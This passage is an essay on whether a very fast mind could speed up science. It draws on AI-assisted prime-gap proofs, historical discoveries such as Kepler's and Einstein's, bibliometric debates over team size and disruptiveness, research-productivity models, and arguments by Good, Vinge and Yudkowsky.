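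Su does not consider 186 a major breakthrough, because the proof stays within the framework that Zhang, Maynard and Tao developed. That seems right. The model did in days or weeks what specialists had not done in 12 years, but it improved an existing method rather than replacing it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of speed of thought, since the companies had far more computing power than Stadlmann and few specialists had worked on the problem since 2014.

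Lewulis's paper on gaps that span three or more primes suggests that some of the remaining improvements were fairly easy to find. For three primes, Stadlmann had earlier lowered the bound only slightly, from 398,130 to 396,504. In October 2026, Lewulis lowered it to 31,140, mainly by replacing Polymath8's high-degree polynomials with a simple function based on one that Maynard had used in 2013. GPT 5.6 Sol suggested the mathematical transform that made the calculation manageable. Another preprint soon lowered the bound to 20,370.

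The race may also have damaged the sharing it depended on. In September Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison 2026). He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. If they did, they would lose the sharing that made Polymath8 work, and AI systems would have fewer new human ideas like Stadlmann's to build on.

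### The classification of finite simple groups

A proof can also be too long for one person to check, as with the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be done one after another and undone. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

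About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in some 500 papers, which total more than 10,000 pages and mostly appeared between 1955 and 1983. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson needed 255 pages to prove that every finite simple group with an odd number of elements belongs to the simplest family. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for the rest of the proof, dividing it into cases that different people could work on separately, much as the watchmaker Hora divided his watches into subassemblies.

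In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, still rested on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved this case in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages, published in 2004. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, caused by a miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions.

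Neither gap made the theorem false. But for about 20 years mathematicians relied on a result whose proof was incomplete, because each specialist knew some of the cases and few people knew how they all fitted together. Dividing a proof into parts makes it possible to write, but people can then easily assume that someone else has finished a part.

The experts are also getting old. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began a shorter and better organised proof in the 1980s so that later mathematicians could learn it. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The tenth came out in 2023, and the series was still incomplete. Young mathematicians have little reason to spend years mastering the proof of a theorem that everyone already accepts. If the last experts die before passing on what they know, later mathematicians might be like the Polar Inuit, who remembered the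 kayak but could not make one. The papers would make the proof easier to recover, but much of the skill needed to read them has never been written down.

A fast mind would have a large advantage here. At an hour a page, one mathematician would need about five years of full-time work to read 10,000 pages, while a mind a thousand times faster would need ten hours. It could keep the whole proof in mind and notice a missing case. A formal proof would also give some protection against missing cases. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and his colleagues finished checking the Feit–Thompson theorem by computer, after six years of work.

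### Kepler and Tycho's observations

In physics, a theory can be wrong even if its reasoning contains no mistakes. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao described how Johannes Kepler discovered this. Copernicus had put the planets on circles around the Sun. Six planets were known, with five gaps between them, and there are exactly five Platonic solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and three others). Kepler proposed in 1596 that the solids fitted into the gaps and determined the sizes of the orbits.

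To test this he needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades recording the planets' positions from an island observatory that the Danish government paid for. Tycho released the data a little at a time, and Kepler eventually took it without permission. The theory of solids was wrong by about 10%. After years of further attempts, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He published these two laws in 1609. He published the third ten years later: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars, for example, is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and 1.524^1.5 gives its period of 1.88 years.

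Patel compares Kepler to a language model set to produce unusual answers, because Kepler tried many odd relationships and kept those that fitted. The book that contains Kepler's third law is mostly about musical harmonies among the planets. Tao agrees that Kepler went through many ideas, but stresses that Tycho's data were ten times more precise than any earlier data.

That precision let Kepler rule out one of his own circular models for Mars, which was wrong by at most 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Older observations were not accurate enough to reveal the error. With only the older data, a fast mind could have thought of the ellipse in an afternoon but would have had no good reason to prefer it. With Tycho's data, it would have saved years, since Kepler says he repeated one long calculation at least 70 times. It could not have shortened Tycho's decades of observation,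 because Jupiter takes 12 years to go round the Sun and Saturn takes 29.

Isaac Newton explained all three laws in 1687. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²r/T². Kepler's third law makes T² proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Christopher Wren, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley had each arrived at this inverse-square rule by 1684. Newton went further, proving that it produces ellipses and extending it to everything with mass.

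Patel also points out that a better theory can predict less accurately than its rival for a long time. He says that Copernicus's system was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. It may be fairer to say that it was no more accurate, because the historian Owen Gingerich compared tables based on the two systems and found errors of similar size. Copernicus published his system in 1543, but no Sun-centred system clearly predicted better than Ptolemy's until Kepler's tables of 1627. Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, and astronomers did not measure one of its consequences, a slight yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars, until 1838.

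Selective copying would have failed here, because someone who always adopted the most accurate astronomer's method would have had no reason to switch to Copernicus's in 1543. His followers liked how his system explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and they turned out to be right. But many people have been wrong to prefer an elegant theory to an accurate one, including Kepler with his solids.

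### Einstein's route to general relativity

General relativity is the strongest case for individual insight. Einstein began in 1907 from the thought that a person in free fall does not feel any weight, and finished in November 1915 with equations that describe gravity as the curvature of space and time. Few physicists thought that Newton's theory urgently needed replacing. Yet Einstein inherited most of his materials:

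| What Einstein inherited | From whom |
|---|---|
| A law of gravity that the new theory had to match in ordinary conditions | Newton, 1687 |
| Precise evidence that all materials fall equally fast | Loránd Eötvös, from 1889 |
| The laws of electricity and light that led him to special relativity | James Clerk Maxwell, Hendrik Lorentz |
| The treatment of space and time as a single geometry | Hermann Minkowski, 1908 |
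| The geometry of curved spaces | Carl Friedrich Gauss, Bernhard Riemann |
| A way to write equations that hold in any coordinates | Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, 1900 |
| An unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit | Urbain Le Verrier, 1859; Simon Newcomb, 1882 |

Einstein also had help. He did not know the mathematics of curved spaces until his friend Marcel Grossmann found it for him in 1912. That winter Einstein wrote down equations very close to the final ones, then rejected them because he wrongly thought they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. He and Grossmann published a different theory in 1913. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that this theory gave Mercury's orbit an extra drift of 18 arcseconds per century, but astronomers had measured about 43.

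The final theory predicts an extra turn in each orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the orbit's average radius and its departure from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury goes round 415 times a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Einstein spent most of those eight years thinking, and the main evidence was decades old. A fast mind with the same ideas could have avoided the three-year detour or got through it in a day. General relativity therefore supports the case for a fast mind much better than Kepler's laws do, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Einstein to make that case. Other tests still had to wait. An expedition went to Crimea to measure how the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and stopped it. This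 was lucky for Einstein, because his prediction at the time was half the correct value. Astronomers confirmed his corrected prediction in 1919.

Nobody knows how long physicists would have taken to find general relativity without Einstein. Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory of gravity by 1913, but it predicted the wrong drift in Mercury's orbit. The mathematician David Hilbert nearly reached the final equations in the same month as Einstein, after hearing him lecture on the problem. In the early 1960s Richard Feynman showed that physicists could also reach Einstein's equations from the theory of particles, by asking how a particle that carries gravity must behave. That route suggests a delay of decades rather than centuries, although Feynman knew what answer he was looking for.

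### Simultaneous discovery

The collective brain hypothesis rests partly on discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and the telephone, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They argued that a discovery comes when the culture is ready for it. The steamboat, for example, could not be invented before boats and steam engines existed. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he and Elinor Barber had studied. He proposed that other people would usually have made even the discoveries credited to one person, if news of the first success had not stopped them from finishing.

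Chance can produce the same pattern. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed this in 1963, and Simonton developed the argument in 1979. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are possible in some period, and that scientists make 1,000 successful finds, each landing on one of them at random. The number of finds per discovery then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 368 discoveries have one finder, and another 368 have none. The rest have several finders, and their numbers come remarkably close to Merton's:

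| Independent finders | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

In this model no discovery is inevitable, and more than a third are never made, yet there are still 264 coincidences. So a long list of coincidences is poor evidence that discoveries are inevitable. The model fails for the 11 cases with six or more finders, which suggests that some discoveries were much easier to make at the time than others. It also assumes that someone could make any of the 1,000 discoveries at any point in the period, whereas Maynard's method made little sense before 2005.

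Both sides rely on lists compiled by looking for coincidences, and the cases are often less alike or less independent than they seem. Newton and Leibniz, for example, developed calculus in quite different forms. In 2026 Hanxin Zhang reached a bound of 240 for prime gaps at about the same time as Stadlmann, which looks like a real coincidence. The burst of results a few days later looks less independent, because Axiom Math was building on her paper and rumours had already spread. The Riemann hypothesis may be another case, since Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a rival draft proof, written without AI, became public on the same day as the AI-assisted one.

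If discoveries are inevitable once the culture is ready, a fast mind would mostly make them earlier. If chance matters as much as Simonton thinks, it would also make some that people would have missed. In the model above, tripling the number of successful finds cuts the share of missed discoveries from 37% to 5%.

Merton thought that great scientists mattered even if others would have made each of their discoveries. In his view, a genius is someone who does alone what would otherwise take many people. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently, but it took 30 of them to make all the discoveries he did.

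## What papers, patents and growth figures show about teams and rising costs

Databases of papers and patents are more useful than case histories for judging how much of science depends on people like Kelvin, because they cover almost everyone who publishes. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams had been replacing individuals in nearly every field for decades. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Researchers cited team papers more often than solo papers, and the gap widened over time.

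This is only a correlation. Promising projects may attract more people, and five authors can tell more colleagues about a paper than one can. Authorship customs also change, so a student who would once have been thanked in a footnote may now be listed as an author.

### Developing ideas and disrupting them

A citation count doesn't distinguish a paper that starts something new from one that improves something familiar. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to separate the two with the disruption index. The index treats a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. For a given paper,

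disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The score ranges from −1 for a paper that purely develops earlier work to 1 for one that completely displaces it.

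*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) gives a score of 0.62 to Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models that later authors then had little reason to cite. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper was unimportant.

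Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Larger teams got slightly more citations, but their work was less disruptive. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Their papers also built on older and less popular work.

About two thirds of the difference in disruptiveness between small and large teams remained when the researchers compared papers by the same person and controlled for subject. So a preference among bold people for working alone can't be the main explanation. But someone may take a speculative idea to one colleague and a well-defined one to a large group, in which case the idea determines the size of the team. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones,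 which suggests that making teams smaller would not be enough to make research more disruptive.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the whole pattern comes from reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and each extra reference makes it more likely that a later paper citing the team's paper will also cite something on its list, which moves the later paper from F to B. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher.

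The deletion itself favours large teams, though. Suppose a paper has 40 references and later authors always cite it together with one particular predecessor. Deleting 30 of the references at random has a 75% chance of removing that predecessor, which would make the paper look disruptive. Huang and Xie accept that deletion raises scores and do not claim that it identifies a cause.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) also propose a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. They tested it on a famous 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object, from sodium. Another group had made one from rubidium shortly before. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, because later authors usually cite it together with the rubidium paper,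 but the new index gives it +0.61.

The new index is flawed because most references are obscure, and a long list of obscure references pushes the average score towards 1. If 1,000 papers cite a given paper and only 150 cite one of its references, the score against that reference can't fall below (1,000 − 2 × 150)/1,000 = 0.7, even if all 150 cite both. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives famous references more weight, but their main results use equal weights.

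Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references, and larger teams were still more likely to write papers in the lowest 5% for disruption. This comparison is fairer than deleting references, and the result supports the claim that large teams tend to develop existing ideas. It doesn't show that large teams write fewer highly disruptive papers, because a group can be overrepresented at both ends of the scale.

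### A few scientists or many

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that important work rests mainly on earlier important work by a few people.

In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Cole and Cole supported the Newton hypothesis. They examined the citations in the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists. According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, 60% of these citations went to researchers at nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists. The Coles tentatively suggested that physics could manage with fewer scientists. They conceded that important papers also cite minor ones, but thought that the scientists who wrote the minor papers were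 easier to replace.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers and ordinary papers would cite work of medium impact equally often. But the highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than ordinary papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

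Neither test can show that science would progress as fast without its minor contributors. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers also cite a good deal of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. Citations can also hide contributors. If a paper combines the results of ten earlier papers and everyone afterwards cites only the new one, the earlier ten look useless.

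Changes in the number of scientists provide a better test. Between 1963 and 1975, the number of new physicists hired by American universities rose and then fell. If only a fixed number of people had the talent, the larger groups of recruits should have contained a smaller proportion of physicists whose work others cited. Stephen Cole and his colleague Meyer found in 1985 that the proportion hardly changed, so Cole abandoned the suggestion that physics could shrink without slowing down. This comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than counting references is, although the job market and funding changed too.

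Open collaborations also fall between the two hypotheses. *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017) reports that a few participants in the Polymath projects did most of the work, but that the small contributions from everyone else were very useful.

### What happens when a star dies

Famous scientists work in lively fields. They may have made those fields lively, or they may have joined them because they were lively already. An early death helps to separate these explanations because its timing has little to do with the state of the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived.

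The star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield after the death. Everyone else published 8.6% more on average, and these extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from newcomers to the subfield. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* mentions that collaborators' overall productivity also falls, by 5–8%, after an eminent scientist dies unexpectedly.

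This is good evidence that the deaths caused the changes, but the reason is less clear. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge the star, or the star's allies may have controlled journals and grants. The newcomers might have done equally good work elsewhere, so 8.6% more papers in one subfield need not mean faster progress overall. Still, the result suggests that a brilliant person can help collaborators while discouraging other approaches. Something similar happened in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, where agents who could all see the current leader stopped exploring too early.

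### When war cut scientists off

Scientists who cite the newest important work also tend to write important papers, but this may be because good scientists know one another. The First World War provides a better test because it cut German and Austrian scientists off from those in Britain, France and later the United States, and a boycott kept them apart after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) estimate in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%.

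They then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with scientists who had relied on research from home. After 1914, for example, the output of American biochemists, who had depended heavily on foreign work, fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had not. Scientists cut off from the other side's leading research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

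The war's other disruptions to research can't explain a difference between biologists and biochemists if they affected all American scientists equally. The result also held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. Scientists probably weren't hiding their use of enemy research either, because citations to prewar foreign research did not fall in the same way.

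Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than others. Both findings favour Newton over Ortega, but they also show how much the best researchers depended on other people. These scientists still had their libraries and everything published before 1914. A lone thinker with a good library would be in much the same position, unless it thought fast enough to work out the missing results itself.

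### The burden of knowledge

Newcomers have more to learn as a field accumulates results. In 2009 Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and argued that people cope in two ways. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can specialise more narrowly, which forces them to work in teams. His data on American inventors showed the changes he expected:

| Measure | Approximate change per decade |
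|---|---|
| Age at first patent | 0.6 years older |
| Specialisation, judged by how rarely an inventor changes field between patents | 6% higher |
| Inventors per patent | 17% more |

Jones later found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years during the twentieth century. If someone's best years run from 30 to 60, starting six years later removes a fifth of them.

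Teams were also larger and inventors more specialised in fields where patents built on a longer chain of earlier patents. This supports Jones's explanation, since a general change in working habits should have affected all fields alike. But it is still a correlation, because nobody has been able to increase the knowledge in a randomly chosen field and observe what its students do. Cheaper communication, grants that favour large groups and a shortage of permanent jobs could also produce older inventors and bigger teams.

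### Research productivity and Moore's law

If each step requires more learning, it should also take more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this using

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

Suppose 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later the same 2% takes 400 researchers. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Bloom and colleagues measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a rise in pay doesn't count as more effort.

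Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace stayed roughly constant for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half about every ten years. Across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

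Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there is no reason to expect a constant number of researchers to produce a constant percentage improvement. After 21 doublings, the next doubling adds about two million times as many transistors per chip as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors as before. Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on whether progress is measured by percentage growth or by the number of transistors added. Percentage growth is the more sensible measure if each doubling is worth about the same to users, but nobody has shown this for every decade of Moore's law.

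The equation also can't explain why productivity fell, since harder problems, duplicated work and bad management would all look alike.

### An equation for producing ideas

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors and a different person from Benjamin Jones, separated two of these causes in 1995. His equation is

new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

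The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the output of new ideas grows when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If λ is 0.75, they produce only about 1.68 times as many (2^0.75), because some duplicate one another's work, as the many independent inventors of the light bulb did.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means past ideas help, as earlier circuits helped Arthur and Polak's program build later ones. A negative φ means past ideas make new ones harder to find, because earlier researchers took the easy ones. The table shows what happens when the stock of ideas doubles. The last column assumes λ is 0.75.

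| φ | New ideas per year from the same researchers | Growth rate of the stock | Researchers needed to restore the old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | unchanged | the same number |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as high | 1.59 times as many |
| 0 | the same number | half as high | 2.52 times as many |
| −1 | half as many | a quarter as high | 6.35 times as many |

The growth rate can fall even when past ideas make researchers more productive in absolute terms, as in the second row. Without extra researchers, the growth rate stays constant only if φ is exactly 1.

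Moore's law looks less discouraging in these terms. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before (1.15^21 ≈ 18). If λ is 1, this gives a φ of about 0.8. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly mainly because the technology advanced so quickly. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, so each doubling of productivity needs eight or nine times as many researchers as the one before.

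These values of φ are not directly comparable, because they depend on how one measures the stock of ideas. A doubling of transistors on a chip is a much smaller achievement than a doubling of what the whole economy produces from the same labour and capital. Growth figures also can't separate λ from φ. The semiconductor figures fit λ = 1 and φ = 0.8 just as well as λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. The difference matters for a fast mind because λ describes the waste among people who work in parallel.

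φ can also change over time. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) describes the Nobel lecture of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which he suggests that better science may let people solve problems that used to be too hard. Derex's spear makers did this when they switched from biting wood to cutting it with stone. An estimate of φ based on the years before such a change would have made later progress look harder than it turned out to be.

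### Has research become less disruptive?

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Park, Leahey and Funk looked for a slowdown in the papers themselves, using the disruption index five years after publication. The average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 for social science papers, and from 0.36 to 0 for physical science papers. Patent scores also fell from 1980 onward. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance".

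"Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time" suggests that researchers are using a narrower range of earlier work. Papers increasingly cite the same few famous papers, older papers and their authors' own papers, and all three habits are correlated with lower disruption scores. The correlation doesn't show that these habits make work less disruptive, because a researcher who sets out to make a small improvement will naturally cite familiar work.

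Park and colleagues saw the similar decline across fields as evidence against the idea that researchers had used up the easy discoveries, since different fields were unlikely to run out at the same time. But a fault in the data could also produce a similar decline everywhere, and Vincent Holst and his colleagues in Belgium argued that such a fault explained much of it. *Nature* published their criticism on 12 August 2026, almost three years after they submitted it.

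If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero and the index is F/F = 1, the highest possible score. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Park's data included about 970,000 papers with this score. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents actually had some. Such errors were more common in older records, so they made older work look more disruptive than it was. For example, if 20% of early papers wrongly scored 1 and the rest averaged 0.04, the overall average would be 0.23, and correcting the records would lower it to about 0.04.

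Correcting these errors removes almost the entire decline, according to the researchers' university, VUB (2026). Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

Park and his co-authors replied in the same issue, having set out their case earlier in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). The 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, while their own study had mainly used Web of Science. Web of Science had references for 45 of the 48 papers that were in both databases. About a fifth of the SciSciNet sample that they could match to other databases was not research. This included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 books by Dr. Seuss, which have no references.

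Park and colleagues also reran the analysis with an adjustment that Holst and colleagues had proposed for papers without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues call this drop large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

Most of the decline goes away after adjustment, as Holst and colleagues say, but a statistically clear decline remains, as Park and colleagues say. In the 2021 version, the unadjusted fall was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the adjusted fall of 0.082 is about a fifth as large. The regression also allows for changes in citation habits, so missing references may not account for all of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. The comparison with Nobel winners makes the remaining decline seem more serious than it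 is. Lin and colleagues found that 21% of 511 Nobel-winning papers score below zero, so a lower average doesn't mean that papers have become worse.

The two groups still disagree about whether Holst's team correctly reconstructed the Web of Science data. Other critics think the index would fall even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growing reference lists lower the index, which is also Huang and Xie's objection to the comparison of team sizes. After adjusting for this growth, Petersen's team found no clear decline between 1995 and 2015. But the steepest fall in Park's data came before 1995, so their result is weak evidence about that fall.

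In February 2026 Park, Leahey and Funk helped to compile an inventory of 105 studies, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The large majority reported a decline in disruptiveness, but many used the same few databases and variants of the same index, so their results are not fully independent. The studies that did not use citation data are more helpful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models and mobile phones. Disruptiveness rose in some fields, such as fetal surgery, and in artificial intelligence after 2014.

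Even if the average really fell, breakthroughs may not have become rarer, because publishing many more small improvements would also lower it. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. A constant number of breakthroughs from a much larger workforce would fit Bloom's finding that progress takes ever more people. However, if missing references inflated the early scores, they also inflated the early count of highly disruptive papers, and the true number may have grown.

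## Arguments and models about what a fast mind would gain

If each advance takes more researchers than the last, one way to keep up the pace is to build machines that do research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

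Good was writing about machines that think better than people. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" for minds that are only faster, and doubted that they would achieve as much as minds that think better. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

Vinge's example suggests that speed can't make up for every lack of ability. But a person, unlike a dog, can follow written instructions and, with enough paper, do any calculation that a computer can, including ones whose results nobody could have guessed. A fast person might therefore reach insights that no ordinary person could, though finding the right instructions could still take impossibly long.

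Vinge also saw a case for speed. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran these mental trials even faster would change the world as much as the rise of humans did. But the trials are only as accurate as the theory behind them. Doing Durand and Lesley's propeller calculations faster, for example, would not have made them more accurate.

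Computer hardware could in principle support a very fast mind. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural signal, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, an hour-long experiment would seem to take more than a year. The comparison shows that physics allows such a machine, but not that anyone knows how to build one.

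### One fast worker and many slow ones

Suppose a project consists of 1,000 steps that each take a day of thought, and the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another has 200 steps. One person needs 1,000 days. Ten people need at least 200 days, because they can't shorten the chain, and hiring another thousand people won't help. A mind ten times faster needs 100 days, and a mind 1,000 times faster needs one. If W is the total work in days and D is the length of the longest chain,

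time for k people ≥ the larger of W/k and D,

time for a mind k times faster = W/k.

The fast mind can imitate the k people by taking turns, doing a little of the first person's work, then a little of the second's, and so on. To do this, it needs all their skills and must remember where each person left off. The k people can't always imitate the fast mind, because some of them will have nothing to do until others finish. However, this comparison covers only thinking. Ten hunters can also watch ten breathing holes at once, which a fast mind with one body can't do.

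Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the length of such chains "serial causal depth". He thinks it explains most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, because inventors had to finish one thing before starting the next. He points out that Intel did not double its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because the most valuable discoveries depended on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

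More generally, Yudkowsky believes that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. In Charles Jones's equation for producing ideas, this would mean a low λ. If the cause is that research steps must happen in sequence, running many copies of an AI system would be as wasteful as hiring many scientists, and only speed would help. If the cause is bureaucracy and poor communication, AI systems might avoid much of the waste. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation, although he admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

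He also argues that counting people greatly overstates how much thinking goes into a problem. Scientists spend years at school learning the same things, and they also sleep, teach and apply for grants. If a scientist spends 20 hours a week thinking about a problem, a mind 1,000 times faster that never stops does as much thinking as 8,400 such scientists (168 × 1,000 / 20).

Yudkowsky's example of a crowd losing to one person is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and more than 50,000 people on the internet. The crowd chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. But Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the evidence. Kasparov's advantage was also skill rather than speed. According to Yudkowsky, the crowd played far better than any of its members could have alone, so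 the game is also evidence for collaboration.

Yudkowsky expects an AI system to get more of its advantage from better algorithms than from speed. Better algorithms would let it reach a conclusion in fewer steps.

### How much people could learn from the evidence they have

A fast mind would need to wait less for new observations if people had overlooked a lot in the old ones. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code that reaches Earth at one bit per second. After seven weeks people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives, and by the fifth picture they know enough about the senders' physics to predict roughly what they will see.

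Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He relies on a result from information theory that one bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty ideal bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

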